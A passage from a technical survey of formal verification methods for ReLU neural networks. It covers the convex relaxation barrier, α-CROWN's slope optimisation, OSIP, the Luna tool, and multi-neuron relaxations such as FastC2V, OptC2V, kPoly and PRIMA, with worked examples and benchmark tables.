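Even so, the bound was fast enough to use in training. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network whose error was 1.80% on unchanged images and provably stayed below 5.82% when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. The same architecture after ordinary training had an error of 1.07% on unchanged images, but the method could not certify any image as robust. This was partly because the network was fragile, as an attack raised its error to 81.68%, and partly because the relaxation was much looser on it. When they solved the linear programs exactly, their fast bound came very close to the optimum on the robustly trained network, where training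 had left few neurons unstable, but not on normally trained or random networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, some derived from geometric regions and others from dual programs. Salman and colleagues showed that most of them follow one scheme, which replaces each activation function separately with a convex region that depends on l and u. The scheme covers interval propagation, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN, DeepPoly, Ehlers's relaxation and the dual of Wong and Kolter. It excludes exact verifiers, verifiers that split a query into cases, and semidefinite relaxations, which use a more general kind of convex program and can capture interactions between neurons in a layer.

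Methods that bound ReLU with lines cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle program with the same l and u, because the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of ReLU between l and u. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of a relaxed problem, as Wong and Kolter do, does not change the optimal value.

Another dual method, by Dvijotham and colleagues, seemed more promising because it starts from the original problem and leaves ReLU unrelaxed. It removes the equations that connect the layers and adds their violations to the objective, each weighted by a multiplier. Salman and colleagues proved that its best bound is the same as the triangle program's. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into separate problems, one for each neuron, that minimise a linear function over the graph of ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over the graph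 as over the triangle around it, so leaving ReLU unrelaxed does not tighten the bound. Salman and colleagues called this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The theorem does not give the distance between the barrier and the exact answer, so Salman et al. measured it. They solved the linear programs for l and u at every hidden neuron, and then the final programs, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments required about 100 million linear programs and more than 22 years of processor time.

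One experiment bounded the robust error, the share of MNIST test images that a network misclassifies after some allowed change. The comparison includes an exact solver with a time limit of one hour. Where it ran out of time, it gives only a range. These are the results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Exact solver | Triangle programs | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
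|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On images altered by an attack | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With Wong and Kolter's method | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Solving all the programs removed 35% to 40% of the fast bound's excess over the true error after ordinary training, and 18% to 26% for the network trained on attacked images. Salman and colleagues judged these gains too small to close the gap. The exception is the last row, where the triangle programs come within about a third of a percentage point of the exact value, but that network has little practical use because it misclassifies 39% of unchanged images.

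The other experiment measured certified radii on larger networks, for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest harmful change that an attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the radius for all networks. An attack may miss smaller harmful changes, so the relaxation accounts for only part of these gaps.

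Salman and colleagues list three sources of the looseness. The relaxation constrains each neuron in a layer separately, errors in l and u carry over into later layers, and every unstable neuron adds some error.

The 2019 negative result applies to verifiers that treat each ReLU as a function of one variable. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this limit with inequalities that involve several of a neuron's inputs.

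### Can a different network avoid the error?

Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one and loose on another. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines which functions have at least one network for which a given relaxation computes the exact output range.

Earlier work had shown that interval propagation fails even for some convex functions of one input, however the network is built. Baader and colleagues found that tighter relaxations can handle a larger class of one-input functions. They also proved that some functions of several inputs have no network that the triangle relaxation analyses exactly, even among piecewise linear functions that are convex and never decrease when an input grows.

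Bollig's three-ReLU network illustrates the problem by computing the larger of two numbers, which is a function of this type. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network reduces to x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with l = −1 and u = 1 for the remaining ReLU. The chord gives an upper bound of x2 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 0.5·(x1 + x2 + 1). This bound reaches 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, although the network's output never exceeds 1.

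### How large the error can become

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, study how far the relaxed outputs can be from the true output at the same input. (They call convex relaxations "unsound" because these allow outputs that the network can't produce. In the usual terminology, such relaxations are sound.) Their theorems concern one relaxed output, which comes from replacing every ReLU with its chord and so turning the whole network into a linear function. That function's largest error is a lower bound on the worst error of the full relaxation, since the relaxation allows other outputs as well.

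The first theorem assumes that the input set contains the zero input, so the largest error is at least the error there, which is easy to calculate. The second theorem assumes that the last layer also applies ReLU, so no output is negative. It shows that the chord network's error is at most the largest upper bound that interval propagation finds for any output.

For the sum h1 + h2 on the test network, the chord network outputs x1 + 2. At the zero input it gives 2 instead of 0, so the largest error is at least 2 by the first theorem. It is at most 4 by the second, and its actual value is 2. But the bound for Query 2 is off by only 1, because it depends on the largest value of the sum, which is 3 for the chord network and 2 for the real one, both at x1 = 1. The error of 2 occurs at the zero input, where neither sum is at its largest. A large error at one input therefore need not cause an equally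 large error in the bound.

Papamichail and colleagues argue that the error grows exponentially with depth if every weight, multiplied by the slope of the chord, is at least 1 in absolute value. This condition is demanding because the slope is below 1 for an unstable neuron, so the weights would have to exceed 1 in absolute value. Even then, terms with opposite signs could cancel.

The paper's experiment used 30 random networks of increasing depth, with weights between −1 and 1. These networks do not meet the condition, yet the error still grew roughly exponentially, probably because each neuron adds up many terms. The average errors are hard to interpret because the chords were computed for inputs within 0.025 of zero, but the paper describes sampling the test inputs from the whole range between −1 and 1, where the chords may not be valid.

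They also tested two small trained networks, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The average error grew linearly with the allowed change per pixel. The chord network's classifications agreed with the original's up to a threshold that varied between classes, then diverged rapidly. At an allowed change of 0.5 or more, the chord network and the original disagreed on nearly every input. Changes that large can turn any image a uniform grey, and the robustness queries in the earlier experiments allow at most 0.4.

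## α-CROWN: choosing slopes for each query

The hand-derived rules are fast but fix every lower slope before the query is given. The triangle program finds the best slopes for the query but needs a solver. α-CROWN computes its bound by back-substitution, as the fast methods do, but treats the lower slopes as variables and adjusts them to raise the bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), it underlies the top two verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

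### The optimisation loop

The verifier first computes l and u for every neuron and gives each unstable neuron a starting slope, usually the one CROWN's rule would choose. It then repeats four steps:

1. Back-substitute from the output to the input with the current slopes, and minimise the resulting expression over the allowed inputs. This gives a proven lower bound on the output.
2. Differentiate that bound with respect to every slope.
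3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Clip the slopes to the permitted range, so that a slope below 0 becomes 0 and a slope above 1 becomes 1.

Write L(x, α) for the expression that back-substitution produces from the slopes α. The loop searches for

max over α in [0, 1] of (min over allowed x of L(x, α)).

For fixed slopes, L is linear in x and the inner minimum has a closed-form solution, so only α needs to be searched. (Xu and colleagues print the outer operation as a minimum, which would select the worst slopes, but LeCates and Wu print it correctly.) Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix products, which machine-learning libraries can differentiate automatically and run on graphics processors (GPUs).

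Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, so every pass gives a sound bound, even if the gradient is poor. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive, or when it runs out of time, and keep the best bound found so far. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. LeCates and Wu note that their tool, like other leading verifiers, uses ordinary floating-point numbers and does not account for rounding errors.

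Searching for slopes multiplies the computation that a fixed rule needs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with zero optimisation steps, and states that running T steps requires T full backward passes. An upper bound on the output needs its own search, because the slopes that give the best lower bound may not give the best upper bound.

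### The search on the test network

With slopes α1 and α2 for h1 and h2, the bound for Query 1 is 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. DeepPoly's slopes, (0, 0), give −0.5. With these slopes, back-substitution reduces the output to 0.5 − x1, which is smallest at x1 = 1. The value of x2 doesn't matter, so we can take x2 = 0. At this worst input, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both equal 1, so z is positive for both neurons and increasing either slope raises that neuron's line α·z. The derivative of the bound with respect to each slope is 1. A step of 0.3 therefore moves the slopes to (0.3, 0.3), where the bound is 0.1, which is enough to prove the property.

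Query 3 starts from a worse position if the verifier uses CROWN's slopes, (1, 1). The substituted output is 2·x1 + 0.5, the worst input is x1 = −1, and both neurons have z = −1 there (again with x2 = 0). The lower lines are now higher if they are flatter, so the derivative is −1 and the slopes fall. These are the first four steps of each search:

| Step | Query 1: both slopes | Query 1: bound | Query 3: both slopes | Query 3: bound |
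|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

In Query 1, the search overshoots the best slope, 1/2, and then jumps back and forth across it. Smaller steps would bring it closer to (1/2, 1/2), where the bound equals the exact minimum of 0.5. LeCates and Wu's tool reduces the step size after every iteration. In Query 3, the fourth step would have taken the slopes to −0.2, but clipping sets them to 0. Without clipping, the line −0.2·z would equal 0.4 at z = −2, above ReLU's value of 0, so the bound would not be sound.

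Query 2 stays at −0.5. Its bound uses only the chords, so all the derivatives are zero and the search has nothing to adjust.

### Why no rule based on l and u can replace the search

α-CROWN proves Query 1 with slopes near 1/2 and Query 3 with slopes near 0. A rule that sees only l and u must use one slope α for both queries, and the earlier comparison of hand-derived rules found no α that proves both.

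Lines that do not pass through the origin don't help either. Suppose the rule returns the lower line a·z + b on [−2, 2], with any slope a and offset b. The proof takes three steps:

1. ReLU(0) = 0, so the line is sound only if b ≤ 0.
2. Substituting the line for both neurons bounds the output of Query 1 by (2a − 1)·x1 + 2b + 0.5, whose minimum is 0.5 + 2b − |2a − 1|. For Query 3, the minimum is 0.5 + 2b − 2|a|.
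3. Since b is at most 0, the bound for Query 1 can be positive only if a lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. The bound for Query 3 can be positive only if a lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/4. No slope satisfies both conditions.

The argument applies to any rule that takes only l and u as inputs and outputs one lower line, whether it is a formula derived by hand, a lookup table or a trained model.

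It does assume that the verifier uses only those lines. Many tools also compute interval bounds and can keep the better result. Intervals alone give 0.5 for Query 3, so a tool that combines them with slope 1/2 proves both queries. This no longer works if we add the neuron h4 = ReLU(1 − x1), which is always on, and replace Query 3 with h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 − 1.5. Since h3 + h4 = 2, this is the same function as before, and its bound from the lines is unchanged. But interval propagation takes the lower limit of each neuron separately and gets −1.5. The fixed rule with slope 1/2 then can't prove the new query with either the lines or the intervals, while the search still finds slope 0.

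### Optimising the intermediate bounds as well

With l and u fixed, the slopes are the variables of the triangle program's dual, so the best slopes give the same bound as the program, though gradient steps may not find them. With one hidden layer, as in the test network, the bound is a concave function of the slopes, so every local maximum is global. In a deeper network, back-substitution multiplies slopes from successive layers together, and the search may stop at a local maximum that isn't global. α-CROWN's bound should therefore be close to the linear program's but never tighter.

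Xu and colleagues found that it often can, because l and u need not stay fixed. The verifier also computes l and u for deeper neurons by back-substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. If it differentiates through those computations, one gradient step can improve the lines for early neurons and tighten l and u in later layers, which shrinks the triangles there. A linear program cannot treat l and u as variables, because the chord formula multiplies and divides by them, which would make the problem nonlinear.

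The test network has only one hidden layer, but adding one neuron after it is enough to show the effect. Let g = ReLU(−(h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5)), whose input is the negative of Query 1's output, and suppose the property to prove is 0.25 − g > 0. Query 1's output is at least 0.5, so g is always 0 and the true value of 0.25 − g is 0.25.

- With DeepPoly's slopes, the verifier can only show that the output of Query 1 is at least −0.5 and at most 2.5. The bounds for g are then l = −2.5 and u = 0.5, so g appears unstable and its chord is (z + 2.5)/6. A triangle program built on these bounds finds that z can be at most −0.5, but the chord still allows g = 1/3 there. Its bound on the property is about −0.08, and the proof fails.
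- With slopes of 1/2, the verifier shows that u = −0.5. Now g is stable, its output is exactly 0, and the bound is 0.25.

In an experiment, Xu and colleagues compared α-CROWN with a linear program that used l and u from back-substitution with fixed slopes. The linear program gave a much tighter output bound than the fixed slopes did, but α-CROWN's bound became tighter still soon after the gradient search began. A new linear program that used the optimised l and u gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

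Joint optimisation does not break the convex relaxation barrier. Tighter l and u always give smaller triangles, and a verifier that solves two linear programs for every neuron, as Ehlers and Salman et al. did, obtains the tightest l and u provable with the triangle relaxation. Joint optimisation can at best match that result. It can improve on linear programs that take l and u from a faster method, as most verifiers did because solving programs for every neuron took too long.

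*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best slopes would introduce no error if each z in a layer could take any value between its own l and u independently of the others. The error that remains comes from combinations of values that those ranges allow but the network can't produce. In Query 2, the chords must be sound even when both neurons have z = 2, which can't happen because the two values add up to 2·x1, which is never more than 2.

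### Keeping the search on course

α-CROWN leaves several choices to the programmer, and LeCates and Wu describe theirs in detail. Their tool, Luna, runs a separate back-substitution for each layer whose l and u it wants to tighten, and each of these has its own set of slopes. The slope that a neuron needs for the final output may not be the one that gives the tightest bounds in the next layer.

Luna adjusts all the sets together, with the sole aim of improving the output bound. LeCates and Wu considered also rewarding tight intermediate bounds directly, but the two aims can conflict, and someone would have to choose their relative weights for each type of network.

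Because the search optimizes only the output bound, it may loosen an intermediate bound if doing so improves the output bound, and the looser bound can make more neurons unstable in later layers. Luna therefore stores the tightest l and u found so far for each neuron and uses them whenever the latest values are worse. On its own, this would stop the search from correcting the slopes that produced the worse values, since small changes to those slopes would no longer affect the output bound. Luna therefore calculates the derivatives as if it had used the latest values.

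Joint optimisation is still standard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists it among the techniques of α,β-CROWN. This verifier combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN, an extension that handles queries split into cases.

### Gains over fixed slopes and linear programs

Xu and colleagues tested the method inside a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a query into cases and computes a bound for each. The queries concerned three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with 3,172 ReLUs (Base), 6,244 (Wide) and 3,756 (Deep). The baseline, BaBSR, bounds each case with a linear program. All methods had one core of an Intel i7-7700K processor, and the versions that use back-substitution also had an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPU. The search took 100 gradient steps for the original query and up to 10 for each case. These are the average times per query, in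 seconds, with a limit of one hour:

| Bounding method | Base, easy queries | Base, hard queries | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, many cases at once | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many cases at once | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Verification with fixed slopes took longer overall than with linear programs, even though the GPU handled many cases at once. Each bound was quick to compute but so loose that splitting made little progress. Optimising the slopes reduced the time by a factor of 2 to 10 even without parallel cases, and by a factor of 4.5 to 44 with them.

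On the easy queries, the full method examined more cases than BaBSR, 2,589 on average compared with 585, but spent about 5 milliseconds on each instead of 0.9 seconds. Part of that difference in speed is due to the GPU, which BaBSR cannot use, but α-CROWN was still significantly faster than BaBSR when run on a single processor core without a GPU. Another GPU method, based on a different dual problem, came much closer to α-CROWN's speed. It took 16 seconds on the easy queries and 628 on the hard ones, slightly less than α-CROWN, but 230 on the Deep network.

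### OSIP: optimising one layer at a time

*OSIP* (Hashemi, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) also optimises the slopes during verification, but one layer at a time. It chooses each layer's slopes to maximise the sum of the lower bounds in the next layer, and makes a separate choice for upper bounds. To save time, it considers only the neurons in the next layer with the loosest bounds (4 in fully connected networks and 200 in convolutional ones). Unlike α-CROWN, it does not revise earlier slopes based on their effect on the final output.

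As written in the paper, the optimisation problem always has slope 0 as a solution. Each z can take any value in [l, u], and l is negative for an unstable neuron, so a positive slope can only lower the minimum. In Query 1, this formulation would miss the benefit of slope 1/2, which appears only when the x1 terms cancel. But the measured results differ from those for slope 0, so the implementation presumably substitutes further back through the network before minimising.

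Hashemi and colleagues compared OSIP with fixed slopes on a 12-core Intel i9-10920X processor. Here are some of the results against the minimum-area rule that DeepPoly uses, where the output range is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds:

| Network and allowed change | Output range: OSIP | Output range: minimum area | Proved: OSIP | Proved: minimum area | Time: OSIP | Time: minimum area |
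|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 12 s | 0.06 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 | 159.7 | 161.2 | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 15 s | 0.15 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.1 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 88 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 12 s | 5 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 900 | 1,900 | 3 of 186 | 10 of 186 | 0.7 s | under 0.01 s |

OSIP gave narrower ranges in all four rows but proved fewer properties in three of them. A property usually depends on the difference between two outputs, and narrower ranges for the individual outputs do not guarantee a better bound on that difference. α-CROWN avoids this mismatch by optimising the bound used to check the property.

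OSIP did better on a much larger network, a version of the image classifier VGG16 with 290,304 ReLUs, trained to recognise traffic signs. It proved 9 of 10 images robust to changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, while DeepPoly proved 5. OSIP took about 18.6 hours per image and DeepPoly 2.7. OSIP also handles max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, more precisely than DeepPoly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slopes. Hashemi and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the max-pooling layers.

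### Luna: the same method in C++

Most verifiers that use α-CROWN rely on auto_LiRPA, a Python library. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ so that verifiers in other languages can call it without starting Python. They compared the two on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, giving both tools 20 optimisation steps, the same initial step size and 300 seconds per query.

The processor tests used 40 cores of a Dell PowerEdge R6525 server. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 queries and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887, where "finished" means that the tool returned bounds, whether or not they proved the property. Luna's average output range was narrower on five benchmark sets, equal on four and up to 0.22% wider on two. With an Nvidia A100 GPU, both tools finished every query, and Luna was about 1.5 to 3.8 times faster. Four of the benchmark sets show the pattern, with Luna's figure first in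 each pair:

| Benchmark set | Output range, processor only | Time, processor only | Time with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 18.82 / 18.82 | 0.5 s / 5.1 s | 2.3 s / 8.4 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 867 / 883 | 1.4 s / 6.2 s | 3.9 s / 13.1 s |
| Approximated controllers (LinearizeNN) | 43.4 / 48.5 | 3.0 s / 6.6 s | 5.0 s / 11.9 s |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 4.63 / 4.62 | 45 s / 137 s | 13 s / 25 s |

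On small networks, most of Luna's advantage is start-up time. In a separate test with networks so small that the analysis took almost no time, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. That gap accounts for nearly all of the difference on the sentence classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have millions of weights, Luna's analysis itself was faster. Both tools took longer with the GPU than without it on the three sets of smaller networks, so the GPU saved time only on the large ones.

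Both tools use the same family of lines, so the differences in output range come from the search. LeCates and Wu found the widest spread on two collision-avoidance properties whose competing outputs are very close together. There, the bound changes little with the slopes, and small differences between the programs lead the two searches to different local optima.

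## Inequalities over several inputs or several neurons

None of the methods so far proves Query 2, because the bound they use depends only on the chords of h1 and h2, and no upper line in z alone can be tighter than the chord. But z is a sum, and many different inputs can give the same sum. A verifier can get a tighter bound than the chords give by using the neuron's inputs separately or by bounding several neurons with one inequality. Either approach shows that h1 + h2 is at most 2, which proves Query 2.

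### One neuron and all its inputs

At x = (1, 0), the neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) outputs 1, but its chord allows values up to 1.5 because the input (0.5, 0.5) has the same z and any convex region must allow 1.5 there. The neuron outputs 0 at (−1, −1) and 2 at (1, 1), and a convex region that contains these two points also contains the segment between them, which reaches 1.5 three quarters of the way along, at (0.5, 0.5). No segment between two points on the neuron's graph exceeds 1 at (1, 0), so a convex region that distinguishes x1 from x2 can have an upper bound of 1 there.

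In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues derive the tightest convex region for any ReLU neuron whose inputs each vary between known limits. For h1, the region keeps the two lower inequalities of the triangle and replaces the chord with two upper ones:

- h1 ≤ x1 + 1
- h1 ≤ x2 + 1

The second inequality, h1 ≤ x2 + 1, holds whether h1 is off or on. If h1 is off, it becomes 0 ≤ x2 + 1, which is true because x2 is at least −1. If h1 is on, it becomes x1 + x2 ≤ x2 + 1, which is true because x1 is at most 1. The average of the two inequalities is the chord, 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, so together they are never looser than the chord.

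For h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the corresponding inequalities are h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ x2 + 1 to the second cancels x2 and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2. The output of Query 2 is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. This is the exact minimum, so these inequalities overcome the convex relaxation barrier.

A neuron with more inputs has a whole family of upper inequalities. Suppose that z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b. For each input, let low be the end of its range that makes z smallest and high the end that makes z largest. Each inequality comes from the following procedure:

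1. Set every input to its high end.
2. Move inputs to their low ends one at a time, in any order, as long as z stays at 0 or above. Let I be the set of inputs moved and r the value of z that remains.
3. Let k be the next input in the order, whose move would make z negative.

The inequality is then

ReLU(z) ≤ (sum over i in I of wi·(xi − lowi)) + r·(xk − lowk)/(highk − lowk).

For h1, z starts at 2. Moving x2 to −1 reduces it to 0, and moving x1 as well would reduce it to −2. So the set I contains only x2, r is 0, and the formula gives h1 ≤ x2 + 1. Moving x1 first gives h1 ≤ x1 + 1.

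The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, there may be about 5·10³⁰, too many to list. But the verifier needs only the one that gives the lowest limit at a particular point, such as the point where the current relaxation is at its worst. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find it by computing what fraction of the way each input lies from its low end to its high end, then moving the inputs in increasing order of that fraction. Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n·log n steps, and a more careful version of the search takes time proportional to n.

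At (1, 0), the fractions for h1 are 1 for x1 and ½ for x2. The search therefore moves x2 first and returns h1 ≤ x2 + 1, which lowers the limit from 1.5 to 1.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that at some points the improvement over the chord grows in proportion to the number of inputs. But their region is the tightest possible only if the inputs vary independently, so some looseness remains in deeper layers.

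### FastC2V and OptC2V

The formula for the family of inequalities is fixed ahead of time, but an inequality is chosen from it during verification, because the choice depends on the point at which the relaxation is to be improved. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers that make this choice in different ways. The "C2V" in their names stands for "Cut-to-Verify", where a cut is an inequality that removes points the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce.

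FastC2V starts with DeepPoly's lines, computes a bound by back-substitution and records the input at which that bound is reached. A forward pass then uses the same lines to compute the hidden neurons' values at that input. At each unstable neuron, the verifier searches for the inequality that gives the lowest limit at this point. If the neuron's current value exceeds that limit, the new inequality replaces the upper line. The verifier then repeats the back-substitution and keeps the best bound found.

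Each neuron still has only one upper line at a time, so the result can depend on the starting point. DeepPoly's bound for Query 2 is 0.5 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1 for any x2. If the starting point has x2 = 0, one round replaces both chords and proves the property. If it has x2 = 1, the chord of h1 is already exact there, so the first round replaces only the chord of h2. The bound's minimum stays at −0.5 but moves to the input (1, −1), and a second round has to replace the chord of h1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran only one round in their experiments.

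OptC2V uses linear programs and keeps all the inequalities it adds. It solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves the program again. The experiments used three rounds for every bound, including the pre-activation bounds l and u of each neuron.

### Several neurons in one inequality

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several neurons together. On the test network, it is possible to derive the joint inequality for h1 and h2 in a few lines. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the sum of the two neurons is

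h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

The chords use only the separate limits |z1| ≤ 2 and |z2| ≤ 2, so they add up to (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. But z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, and both lie between −2 and 2. The pair (z1, z2) is therefore confined to a diamond in which |z1| + |z2| is at most 2, and

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

The right-hand side equals x1 + 1, which is at most 2, so this inequality also proves Query 2 with the exact bound of 0.5.

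In this example, the joint inequality is strictly stronger than those for the separate neurons. Combining it with h2 ≥ 0 gives h1 ≤ x1 + 1, and combining it with h2 ≥ z2 gives h1 ≤ x2 + 1, so it implies everything that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' method finds for h1. The same is true for h2. The difference matters for the property h3 − h1 − h2 + 0.5 > 0, whose exact minimum is also 0.5:

| Upper inequalities for h1 and h2 | Lower bound on h3 − h1 − h2 + 0.5 |
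|---|---|
| Chords | −0.5 |
| One neuron, separate inputs | −0.5 |
| Both neurons jointly | 0.5 |

At x = (0, 0), the best region for each neuron on its own must include an output of 1, because 1 is halfway between the neuron's outputs of 0 and 2 at opposite corners of the input square. The separate regions therefore allow both neurons to output 1 at once, while the joint inequality limits their sum to 1 at that input.

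This inequality would be unsound if z1 and z2 could both equal 2. The verifier needs the network and the input set to rule that out, so a generator function that receives only l and u could not return the inequality.

### kPoly: exact hulls for small groups

In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a verifier called kPoly that computes such inequalities automatically. Their first example uses the same diamond and gives the inequality derived above. For each layer, kPoly works as follows:

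1. It divides the unstable neurons into groups of k, putting neurons with large triangles together, since these have the most to gain.
2. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the z values with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, leaving out the sum with only zeros. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 limits, or 8 for a pair.
3. It splits the region described by these limits into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each on/off pattern. Within a piece, every ReLU is linear.
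4. It computes the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex region that contains them all, and adds the resulting inequalities to a linear program.

The computation in the third and fourth steps grows quickly with the size of the group, because the hull has two dimensions per neuron, one for z and one for h. kPoly therefore computes hulls directly only for groups of two or three. For a group of five, it computes the hulls of all ten subsets of three and combines their inequalities.

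On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that encloses all ten outputs. It fell from 4.5·10¹⁴ with triangles to 5.1·10⁷ with pairs and 3.0·10⁵ with groups of three. Much of this reduction comes from multiplying ten ranges together. The typical range of a single output became about five times narrower with pairs and about eight times narrower with groups of three.

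How kPoly groups the neurons seems to matter less. For a small convolutional network, it proved 20 of 100 images robust with triangles, 35 with its usual groups and 34 with random groups.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used networks and images from the kPoly experiments, so the methods can be compared. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no harmful change, which is an upper limit on how many could be proved robust.

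| Network and allowed change | DeepPoly | Triangle programs | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100, 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
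| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle programs on every network except the large convolutional one, although it keeps only two lines per neuron. One well-chosen line below the chord usually helped more than the triangle's extra lower line. FastC2V was also much faster than the triangle programs. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 for DeepPoly, 2,825 for the triangle programs and 3,451 for OptC2V. Across the seven networks tested, OptC2V took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the triangle programs.

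OptC2V proved more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, although it considers each neuron separately. Some of these differences may come from the implementations. The version of DeepPoly in the kPoly experiments proved 711 images on the large convolutional network, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' version proved 652. That gap is wider than the one between OptC2V and kPoly. OptC2V and kPoly exploit different dependencies, so a verifier could use both.

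### PRIMA: approximate hulls for overlapping groups

kPoly puts each neuron in only one group, so it misses dependencies between groups. Using every possible group would be too expensive, since a layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, take a middle course. They divide a layer into sets and, within each set, choose groups of three to five neurons that may share a limited number of members. Larger sets and more overlap give tighter bounds but take longer.

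To handle more groups, PRIMA replaces exact hulls with approximations that use two shortcuts. The first keeps the number of dimensions low by adding a group's outputs one at a time instead of all at once. For h1 and h2, PRIMA cuts the diamond along z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, adds h2 to the pieces and merges each pair of pieces on either side of z2 = 0 into one convex region. It then adds h1 and merges the two remaining regions.

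The second shortcut speeds up each merge. PRIMA translates the two regions into a dual form, in which every inequality becomes a corner point and the convex hull becomes an intersection. An exact algorithm would add one region's inequalities to the other region one at a time and compute all the new corners after each addition, so the number of corners could grow exponentially. PRIMA adds all the inequalities at once and computes new corners only on straight lines that connect an old corner inside the intersection to one outside it. It may miss some corners, and each missing corner is a missing inequality in the original form. The resulting region can therefore be too large but never too small, so the relaxation stays sound.

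Müller and colleagues prove that the merge takes polynomial time and is exact in up to three dimensions. In their hardest tests, the merge was about 100 times faster than an exact hull computation. This let PRIMA process up to 100 times as many groups as earlier methods. On ReLU networks, PRIMA proved up to 20% more images robust than existing verifiers, according to the paper's published version. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) later used PRIMA's inequalities in a verifier that also splits queries into cases.

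### Wrapping the hull from below

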